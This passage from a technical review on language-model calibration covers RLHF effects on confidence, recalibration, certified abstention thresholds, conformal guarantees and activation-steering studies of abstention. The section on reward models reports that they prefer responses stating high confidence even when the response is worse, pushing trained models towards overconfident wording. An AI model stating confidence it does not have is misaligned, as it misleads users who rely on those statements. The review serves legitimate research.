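Developers still rarely publish plots like OpenAI's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outsiders cannot make the before-and-after comparison for closed models because they have no access to the base versions.

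### Two experiments that found little harm from RLHF

Two studies from 2023 seem to support the opposite conclusion. Both started from LLaMA-7B and applied RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) first trained the model to follow instructions, then applied RLHF. It measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia sentence, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data made it worse still. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 examples. It worsened less with more varied conversations written by volunteers. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned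 model did not make calibration significantly worse, even after three passes.

To save computation, the researchers ran RLHF with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their experiments showed that LoRA also limits the damage from instruction tuning, so the RLHF result may be due more to LoRA than to RLHF. In addition, the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

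*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler substitute for RLHF. The method samples several responses, selects the one a reward model scores highest, and trains the language model to predict it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The paper compared this method with ordinary RLHF, starting from both the base model and a version tuned on about 12,000 human-written demonstrations. The table gives the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU.

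| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

Taking the square root of each figure gives the typical gap in percentage points. RLHF reduced this gap from about 15 to 13 points when it started from the base model, and increased it from about 9 to 10 points when it started from the instruction-tuned model. The one-point increase could be chance, since it comes from a single test.

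#### What could reconcile the results

The strength of training explains part of the disagreement. When Mukobi and colleagues applied RLHF to base LLaMA, the reward did not rise significantly, so the improvement in the first row comes from a run that largely failed at its main purpose. When they started from the instruction-tuned model, the reward rose considerably and calibration got slightly worse. This fits the earlier argument that tuning makes a model overconfident by pushing probability towards rewarded answers. A run that hardly raises the reward has little of this effect, and LoRA may have limited the effect in the other study.

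A model that starts with a typical gap of 15 points has more room to improve than one that starts with a gap of 9, and the GPT-4 base model started with almost no gap.

Task format may explain why instruction tuning itself helped in one study and hurt in the other. Base LLaMA had little training in answering with a letter, and a little instruction tuning teaches the format. On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues found that one pass through the volunteers' conversations left the model better calibrated than the base model, but later passes reversed the gain. Supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithmic score, but this rewards accurate probabilities only on text like the training data, and a few thousand similar examples poorly represent the other questions a model has to answer.

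That would also explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's calibration was worst after DPO rather than after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data can change which of the two stages harms calibration more. None of these three comparisons measured ranking.

### Retraining a tuned model to be calibrated

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse and also tried to reverse it. They chose four tuned models for their notably poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. Their results therefore show that the problem can be serious, but not how common it is.

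The proposed remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the preference-tuned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions to raise the probability of the correct letter, again using the logarithmic score as the loss. The table compares this method with temperature scaling. The first three columns of figures give the ECE on new questions from the same three datasets, and the last three give the ECE on ARC-Challenge, a science test that the training did not include.

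| Model | Tuned | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | ARC: tuned | ARC: temperature scaling | ARC: calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

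On familiar kinds of questions, fine-tuning did better than adjusting the temperature for all four models. On ARC, it did clearly better for two models, about the same for one, and worse for Vicuna. In a separate test judged by GPT-4, the retrained models did about as well as the originals, and the retrained OLMo did clearly better, so fine-tuning seems to have preserved the benefits of preference tuning.

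Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as a product of RLHF, but Mukobi and colleagues name it among models made with supervised fine-tuning alone. If Mukobi and colleagues are right, Vicuna's ECE of 0.142 arose without any preference tuning, which would support the finding that instruction tuning can cause much of the miscalibration.

A second version of the method also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 43–63% to 60–85%, but the ECE was higher than with the first version, at 0.047 to 0.099. The paper explains this with a critical accuracy, the highest that a model can reach while remaining perfectly calibrated. Below it, training can restore calibration without reducing accuracy, and above it some calibration error must remain. Nobody knows where this limit lies for a real model. The limit can apply only to training, since a later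 correction could always bring the ECE to zero by giving every answer the same confidence.

When the researchers trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, it drifted towards random guessing. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero, but its accuracy was 25%, which is chance for questions with four options.

Preference tuning clearly worsened calibration in the four models, and further fine-tuning largely restored it. The paper does not measure ranking. Unlike temperature scaling, fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can reorder its answers by confidence, for better or worse. Anyone who plans to use the retrained model for abstention would therefore still need to measure its risk–coverage curve.

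### Rewards for sounding confident

Training with a reward model may also make a language model express high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and added confidence scores out of 10. They compared two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and one with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other copy, even when the response was the worse of the pair.

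This experiment concerns the confidence score a model writes in its text, not the probability it assigns to that text. A model can learn to write "Confidence: 10" while its token likelihoods stay informative, or the reverse. The bias is therefore a good explanation for confident wording, but only a possible one for inflated likelihoods.

Leng and colleagues also compared Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after PPO, on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. They conclude that PPO made stated confidence worse in both calibration and ranking, but their figures are mixed. For Llama, the ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, so calibration improved in those, while the AUROC rose in six and fell in six. Llama's AUROC was never above 0.68 before or after PPO, so its stated confidence ranked answers weakly even before PPO.

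ECE can fall because accuracy rises, even if the model's stated confidence does not fall. On GSM8K with written reasoning, PPO raised Llama's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If stated confidence was above accuracy in every group, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. In that case, average confidence rose slightly, from about 98.5% to 99.6%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more.

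The same problem can affect any comparison of ECE between models with different accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compared small and large models from the same families before and after equalising their accuracy. The model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse after the adjustment, in up to 65% of comparisons when agreement between samples was the confidence score. The study did not compare models before and after tuning, but tuning also changes accuracy, so a raw change in ECE can still mislead. The GPT-4 comparison is probably safer than most because the exam scores were so close.

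Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains a point if s is 1 and loses a point if s is 0. A response that scores one point below average loses a point if s is 1 and gains a point if s is 0.

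Both remedies usually lowered the ECE but did not always improve ranking. When Llama answered science exam questions from SciQ directly, its ECE was 0.068 with ordinary PPO and 0.027 with a retrained reward model. However, its AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.612, so its score was worse for selecting answers with a fitted cut-off, despite the better calibration.

### Does the order survive?

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that RLHF compresses a model's uncertainty into a narrow range without reordering it, which destroys calibration but preserves ranking. In its test on 790 questions, a score based on the average entropy of the next-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.599. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, reduced the ECE to 0.021.

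An AUROC of 0.599 for a tuned model is weak evidence that tuning preserved the ranking, because the ranking may have been better before tuning. The correction did little for selection, since the corrected confidence scores were well calibrated but almost uninformative. The Brier score improved from 0.285 to 0.247, but giving every answer a confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

Ranking can also fail when scores tie. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and the larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. As with Qwen's tied semantic entropies, a system using these scores must accept or reject all of a model's tied answers together.

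Even so, after a correction fitted to data, GPT-4o's ECE on MMLU was only 4.8%. Other model families were less prone to extreme confidence, so something in OpenAI's training may cause it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the cause is preference tuning without access to the base models.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that AUROC is less useful than calibration in deployment because it does not measure whether confidence values match actual accuracy. That is reasonable when a person reads the confidence value and decides what to do, but not when a system only compares it with a fitted cut-off.

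### One model trained three ways

In the most controlled comparison, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (July 2026), Li, Du and colleagues used three methods to train copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same mathematics problems.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer.
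- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward only when the final answer was right.
- In on-policy distillation, the model also wrote its own solutions, but the larger model supplied a target for the probabilities at every token.

None of these methods is preference tuning. The reward in the second method came from checkable answers, and the starting model had already been through Alibaba's instruction tuning. The study shows how different kinds of further training change confidence, but not what happens when a base model first learns from people's preferences. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of only 0.0001, so it barely limited how far the reward could move the model.

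Nor is the confidence score a likelihood. At each position, Li and colleagues take the 20 most probable next tokens and average their negative log-probabilities:

c = −(1/20) Σ log p

Low probabilities raise the score, so it is high when one token dominates and the others have almost no chance. With only two candidates, an even split gives (0.69 + 0.69)/2 = 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. The score does not depend on which token the model then writes, so a position where one token dominates counts as confident even if the model writes an improbable token there.

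#### Before the reasoning starts

The researchers computed the score for the first token alone, before the model had written anything. They then sampled many solutions to each problem, took the most common answer, and checked whether the score was higher for problems where that answer was correct. A system could use such a score to pass hard problems to a stronger model without attempting them.

Next they tested whether confidence over a finished solution helps choose an answer. They sampled 256 solutions per problem and compared three rules: a vote among all the solutions, a vote among the most confident 10%, and the answer from the most confident solution. The table gives averages over four tests: three competition papers (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) and MATH500, a set of 500 mixed problems.

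| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, top 10% vote | Accuracy, single most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's early confidence tended to be higher on problems it got wrong than on those it got right, with an AUROC below 0.5 on all four tests. A system that abstained on its least confident problems would therefore have tended to skip the ones it could solve. The lowest AUROC, 0.180 on AMC 2023, is weak evidence by itself because that test has 40 problems and the model's vote missed only about five. But on MATH500, where the vote missed about 84, the AUROC was 0.255, far too low to be chance.

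This model's early confidence contains information because it is reliably backwards, although Li and colleagues describe it as uninformative. Reversing its sign would give an average of 0.680, higher than that of any other model in the table. A designer with marked problems could discover and use the reversal, but one who assumed that higher confidence is better would do worse than chance. Relying on the reversed score for other subjects would also be risky, since nobody has a good explanation for the reversal.

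#### After the reasoning is finished

The results differ for finished solutions. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, a vote among the most confident 10% of solutions was right 5.4 percentage points more often than a vote among all solutions. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the other two trained models by about 5 points and left the starting model's accuracy almost unchanged.

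The average gain depends heavily on small tests. AIME 2025 and AIME 2024 have only 30 problems each, so the gain of 11.4 points on the first amounts to between three and four problems, and the gain of 6.7 points on the second amounts to two. There was no gain on AMC 2023. Repeating the sampling five times reduced the effect of chance on the solutions, but not on which problems each test contains. The most reliable evidence is the gain of 3.5 points on MATH500, or about 17 problems.

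Even for this model, choosing the single most confident solution was slightly less accurate than using the full vote. Confidence helped remove poor solutions but could not replace a vote among the good ones.

The relationship between confidence and correctness also changed as a solution progressed. After reinforcement learning, right and wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems had almost the same confidence at first, then diverged once the model had settled on an approach. After distillation, right solutions began with higher confidence, but wrong ones later overtook them. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap stayed fairly steady throughout, which made confidence useful for stopping poor attempts early. On AIME 2024, cutting the token budget to 30% by abandoning low-confidence attempts raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%.

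An average over the whole solution mixes useful positions with useless or misleading ones. Li and colleagues therefore averaged over only the last 40% of each solution from the model trained with reinforcement learning. When only the most confident 5% of solutions voted, accuracy rose to 63.5%, which was 6.1 points above the full vote. For the distilled model, they used the first 60% of each solution instead. Filtering then reduced accuracy by less, but accuracy was still below that of the full vote.

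#### Choosing an answer is not the same as abstaining

The vote compares solutions to the same problem, whereas abstention requires comparing answers to different problems, so a score can work well for the vote and poorly for abstention. In an invented example, right solutions to an easy problem score 2.0 and wrong ones 1.8, while right solutions to a hard problem score 2.6 and wrong ones 2.4. Choosing the higher score gives the right solution to each problem. But if the system answers the easy problem correctly and the hard one incorrectly, any threshold that accepts the right answer (2.0) also accepts the wrong one (2.4).

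The gain of 5.4 points is therefore evidence about ranking solutions within a problem. Li and colleagues also pooled the solutions to all the AIME 2024 problems. After reinforcement learning, right solutions clustered at high confidence and many wrong ones had clearly lower confidence. This is closer to what is needed for abstention, but the pool covers only 30 problems, and those with many right solutions may account for much of the separation.

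## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A badly calibrated likelihood can still be usable if the designer has a few hundred questions with known answers. The designer can use them to correct the scores so that they match accuracy, and then set the threshold with Chow's rule. Alternatively, the designer can leave the scores as they are and use the questions to find a threshold where the error rate is provably below a limit.

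### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted to the labelled examples. A constant above 1, like the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used, makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

When a model chooses between two options, its probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits. The correction divides every gap by the same number, which preserves their order, so it cannot change how the verdicts rank. With three or more options, both softening and sharpening can change the ranking, as the earlier example showed for softening. A question with option probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 ranks above one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but a temperature of 0.5 changes the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.63 and reverses the order. Sharpening raises the top probability less on the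 first question because the second option is almost as likely.

A single temperature works better for multiple-choice letters than for sentences, because few of the tokens in a sentence carry facts, and a temperature fitted to all of them may leave the factual ones overconfident. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore add a small network that uses the model's last internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token. They train it on general instructions with responses from GPT-4. Training raises the probability of the model's most probable token when that token matches the response, and otherwise pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. The table shows the ECE of two chat models.

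| Model and test | Uncorrected | One temperature | Adaptive temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

All the candidates for a given token share one temperature, so their order stays the same and greedy decoding produces the same answers. But different questions get different temperatures, which can change how the questions rank by confidence. The paper does not measure this ranking, but one result suggests that it can get worse. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TriviaQA, a single temperature and adaptive temperatures gave almost the same ECE (0.065 and 0.061), but the single temperature gave a better Brier score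 (0.185 against 0.200). Accuracy was the same, so the adaptive version probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

### Certifying a threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a procedure that limits the error rate on new questions, for any trained model and any confidence score. Recalibration does not limit how wrong the corrected scores can be on those questions.

1. Run the model on labelled questions that played no part in its training, and record each answer's confidence and whether it is right.
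2. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
3. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, abstain on everything.

If n answers pass the threshold and k of them are wrong, the upper bound is the error rate b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

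Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n, and δ is the acceptable chance of a false certificate, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. A higher error rate would make so few errors even less likely.

If none of the accepted answers is wrong, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence then requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 accepted answers. One error raises the requirement to 473, and two raise it to 628. Only accepted answers count, so a threshold that accepts 40% of questions requires about 750 labelled questions even with no errors.

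A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by giving 299 accepted answers without an error. To pass reliably, a designer needs either a system with an error rate far below the limit or many more examples.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers, with the confidence level set at 99.9% and the highest class probability as the score. On a set of photographs with ten classes and an error limit of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a hundred classes and an error limit of 2%, it accepted only 21.3%.

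*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same approach to seven open language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy over ten sampled answers as the score. It compares the exact bound above with a simpler one from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. The simpler bound needs far more data. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence would take 14,979 accepted answers without an error. On TriviaQA with a limit of 5%, it gave no usable threshold for six of the seven models in any of 100 random splits of the data.

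### Why searching needs a correction

The figure of 299 assumes one threshold, fixed in advance. A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to choose one that passed by luck. Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice the thresholds accept many of the same answers, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

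The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the required number of accepted answers without an error rises from 299 to 757. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search, which tries only about log₂ m thresholds for m labelled examples. With 5,000 examples, it tries 13 thresholds and requires 554 accepted answers without an error.

Binary search works best when a stricter threshold always lowers the error rate, but a stricter threshold can also raise it. In the earlier table of ten answers, the error rate rose from 1/6 to 1/4 when the number of answers given fell from six to four. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the search may therefore end at a threshold that misses the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure also reports the bound for its final threshold, so a designer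 can check the bound against the target before relying on the system.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. It starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it one step at a time, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold wrongly only if it passes the first one whose true error rate is too high, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Dong and Shinnou divide δ in their proof but use the full δ in their experiments, citing fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure. Their published algorithm instead checks every score in the calibration set and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, so the proof does not cover the version they tested. This may matter in practice, because Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an exact counterexample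 for a related method, in which keeping the loosest passing threshold violates the target. Their method certifies a safe threshold on separate data, then searches only a limited number of steps beyond it.

A valid certificate is less reassuring when certificates are rare, because the confidence level covers all attempts, including those that find no usable threshold. In Dong and Shinnou's tests on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, Vicuna 13B met the 5% limit under the exact bound in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14, its error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%. These splits probably passed because their calibration questions happened to be unusually easy for the model.

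### Guarantees about other quantities

Conformal methods use a calibration set to give guarantees that hold for any data distribution. Several apply to abstention, but not all of these limit the error rate among answered questions.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, and they don't count abstentions as errors. With a limit of 5%, a system that receives 1,000 questions may give up to 50 wrong answers. Those 50 would be 12.5% of its answers if it answered 400 questions, and half if it answered 100.

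This quantity is easier to control because a stricter threshold can never raise it. The method uses the loosest threshold for which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration questions, answered or not, and α is the limit. For a limit of 1%, 99 questions with no wrong answers are enough. But the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can produce a system that exceeds the limit. The paper also gives versions that hold with high probability, which require a larger safety margin.

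In a more recent method, the designer chooses how many questions to answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, set the threshold so that the system answers at least a chosen share of new questions. They then derive a minimum accuracy for those answers from Bayes' rule:

accuracy among answered ≥ (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered

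Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and a threshold that accepts half of its answers keeps 70% of the right ones. Ignoring small corrections for sample size, the minimum accuracy among the answers users see is then 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 84%. The designer cannot set this accuracy in advance. The derivation also treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 1,000 questions, that figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the minimum is partly an estimate.

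Other conformal methods control a loss that is not an error rate. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets one model act when its first choice is clearly ahead and otherwise passes a shortlist to a more cautious model or a person. It limits the average loss from restricting the choice to the shortlist, as measured by the cautious model's scores. Anyone relying on a guarantee needs to know what it limits and whether it holds for one calibration set or on average across calibration sets.

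### A poor ranking costs coverage

All these methods accept any confidence score, even a random one. But a random score cannot lower the error rate, so if the model's overall error rate is above the limit, the system must abstain on everything.

At the other extreme, a perfect ranking would let the system withhold only wrong answers. If the model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the limit is α, the highest possible coverage is (1 − μ)/(1 − α). *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotte's proof of a matching minimum abstention rate. The next table compares this ideal with Dong and Shinnou's results on TriviaQA, using the exact bound and a limit of 5%.

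| Model | Error rate, answering everything | Coverage with a perfect ranking | Actual coverage | Splits with no usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 87.5% | 29.9% | 99 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 88.1% | 23.8% | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 92.1% | 39.0% | 4 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 92.8% | 67.0% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 93.1% | 56.7% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 93.2% | 71.6% | 0 |
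| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 96.0% | 62.1% | 0 |

Qwen2.5 14B made the fewest errors but answered fewer questions than Llama 3.1 8B, probably because semantic entropy was worse at picking out its errors. Phillips and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen model often repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, which would make its errors harder to detect with semantic entropy. Part of the gap between actual and ideal coverage comes from the safety margin that a finite calibration set requires. That margin seems modest here, since most of the models had actual error rates of about 4%.

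Likelihood has the same problem on long answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro with two scores, the log-probability of the greedy answer and the number of sampled answers that agreed with it. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, the two scores led to similar abstention rates. On a dataset with many long answers, the system had to abstain considerably more often when it used log-probability.

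The clearest test of whether miscalibration or poor ranking limits coverage comes from outside language models. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) studied a system that sends each input to either a large model made of 1,500 decision trees or a single small tree. A classifier estimates whether the small tree would do nearly as well on each input. A threshold on this estimate limits the share of inputs sent to the small tree on which it does unacceptably worse. They tested the system on 35 datasets, with about 300 calibration examples each.

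At one tolerance level, the small tree was good enough on 74% of inputs. With an error limit of 20%, the system could have sent it 92.5% of all inputs if the ranking had been perfect, but it sent only 44.6%. The classifier's median AUROC was only 0.58. Recalibration reduced its ECE from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed coverage by at most 2.5 percentage points, as expected, because it preserves the order of the scores.

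The paper also gives an exact condition for a usable threshold to exist. In terms of answers, if a model is right on a share π of questions, some threshold must satisfy

(share of right answers kept) / (share of wrong answers kept) ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

For a model that is right 70% of the time, this ratio is about 8 with an error limit of 5%, and about 42 with a limit of 1%. An average measure such as AUROC cannot show whether any threshold reaches the required ratio. At a stricter tolerance, where only 16% of inputs were suitable for the small tree, the required ratio was 21. The classifier's AUROC was 0.70, but the system sent no inputs to the small tree.

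The study's guarantee was less reliable than its result on ranking. With a limit of 10%, the measured failure rate exceeded the limit in 7 of the 34 cases (21%) where the system found a threshold, although δ was 10%. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to small groups of accepted examples. Their search may also have contributed, because it starts from the loosest threshold and takes the first that passes, without dividing δ among the thresholds it tests.

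### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

The guarantees assume that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that both come from the same source and their order carries no information. A new group of users, a different topic, an update to the model or even a change in the mix of questions can break this assumption. Suppose a threshold accepts 400 easy questions with an error rate of 2% and 100 hard ones with an error rate of 15%, so the overall error rate is 4.6%. With 100 easy questions and 400 hard ones, the same model and threshold would have an error rate of 12.4%. Reweighting the calibration examples can correct for a known change in the mix, but estimating the weights adds uncertainty.

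The labels must also reflect what users count as an error. Liu and colleagues studied models that turn questions into database queries. The usual test marks a query as right if it returns the expected result on one database, so a query with the wrong meaning can pass by coincidence. The researchers set a limit of wrong answers to 10% of all questions, but two database experts who judged the answers of two models found wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of questions. Running each query on several databases did not solve the problem, because this stricter automatic test rejected many acceptable answers and still accepted some wrong ones.

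Online methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the threshold during use. The algorithm in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) needs only a thumbs up or down on each answer. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 thresholds and picks a threshold for each question at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then reduces the weights of thresholds that lead to errors or needless abstentions. One rating gives information about many thresholds. For example, if the system gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have let it through.

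Over time, the error rate among answered questions approaches the target or falls below it. This holds even if an adversary chooses the questions, provided that the system keeps answering a reasonable share of them. But convergence is slow. With a 10% target, after 60,000 questions with half of them answered, the formula still allows an error rate of about 20%, at 95% confidence.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.4 with a 10% target and a mix of TriviaQA and a harder set of questions that people had typed into Google. After 60,000 questions, the error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set, and 13.8% when four fifths did. On the harder questions alone, the error rate was about 16% to 21% across the mixes and models, so users who asked mainly those would have seen more errors than the target allowed in either case. When the researchers switched the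 score partway through from agreement between samples to log-likelihood, the error rate still moved towards the target, but the system abstained more and took longer to get there.

The ratings in these experiments came from another model, which had access to the correct answers and agreed with human graders about 92% of the time. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may give a convincing false answer a thumbs up. The algorithm would then control the rate of errors that users notice, and the true error rate could be higher.

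## Do models act on their own confidence, and does training them to abstain help?

A threshold applied outside the model works even if the model never writes "I don't know". But many chatbots decline some questions without any outside rule. To find out whether they decline the questions they are most likely to get wrong, researchers have to give a model the chance to abstain and record what it does.

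### Confidence and abstention in GPT-4o

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and gave GPT-4o 1,000 of the questions. At first the model had four options and could not abstain. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of the option it chose, softened by a temperature of 4.1 that they had fitted on another 1,000 questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90.

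The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option. They told the model that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that it should choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer. GPT-4o chose 5 on 56.6% of the questions. The confidence figures came from the earlier round, so the fifth option could not have influenced them.

To find out what predicted these abstentions, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

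log-odds of abstaining = β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty

The difficulty score was the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, with the options reshuffled each time. A larger version of the statistical model added numerical representations of the question's wording and topic, and a measure of how easily a search found relevant text. In that version, a one-standard-deviation change in confidence shifted the log-odds by 0.99, about ten times as much as a similar change in any other predictor. Once the model included confidence, difficulty added little (p = 0.053).

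GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, but its abstention rate changed gradually around that point. The fitted curve implies that it abstained on roughly 73% of questions at 57% confidence and 27% at 97% confidence.

Confidence mattered far more than the alternatives, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, on a scale where 0 means predicting no better than the average abstention rate and 1 means predicting perfectly. Abstaining also improved accuracy only modestly. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, 5.4 points higher than when it answered everything. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that a threshold applied outside the model could reach about 94% accuracy while answering the same share of questions. The prompt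 may explain some of this gap, since option 5 was closer in meaning to "none of these" than to "I don't know", and Kadavath and colleagues had found that a "none of the above" option harms accuracy. Adding the option also changed GPT-4o's leading answer on 18% of the questions.

The models' stated confidence also predicted when they abstained. The researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and large models from DeepSeek and Qwen).

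### Changing a model's confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have a common cause, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on a model's activations. They used Gemma 3 27B because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to GPT-4o's activations. From questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 where its best answer was much more probable than the abstention option and 25 where the gap was small. They subtracted the average activations for the small-gap questions from the average for the large-gap ones. They then added the resulting direction to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions.

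Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without intervention. Its abstention rate, averaged over the most responsive layers, was 66.5% with the strongest subtraction and 7.0% with the strongest addition. The paper attributes 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given confidence.

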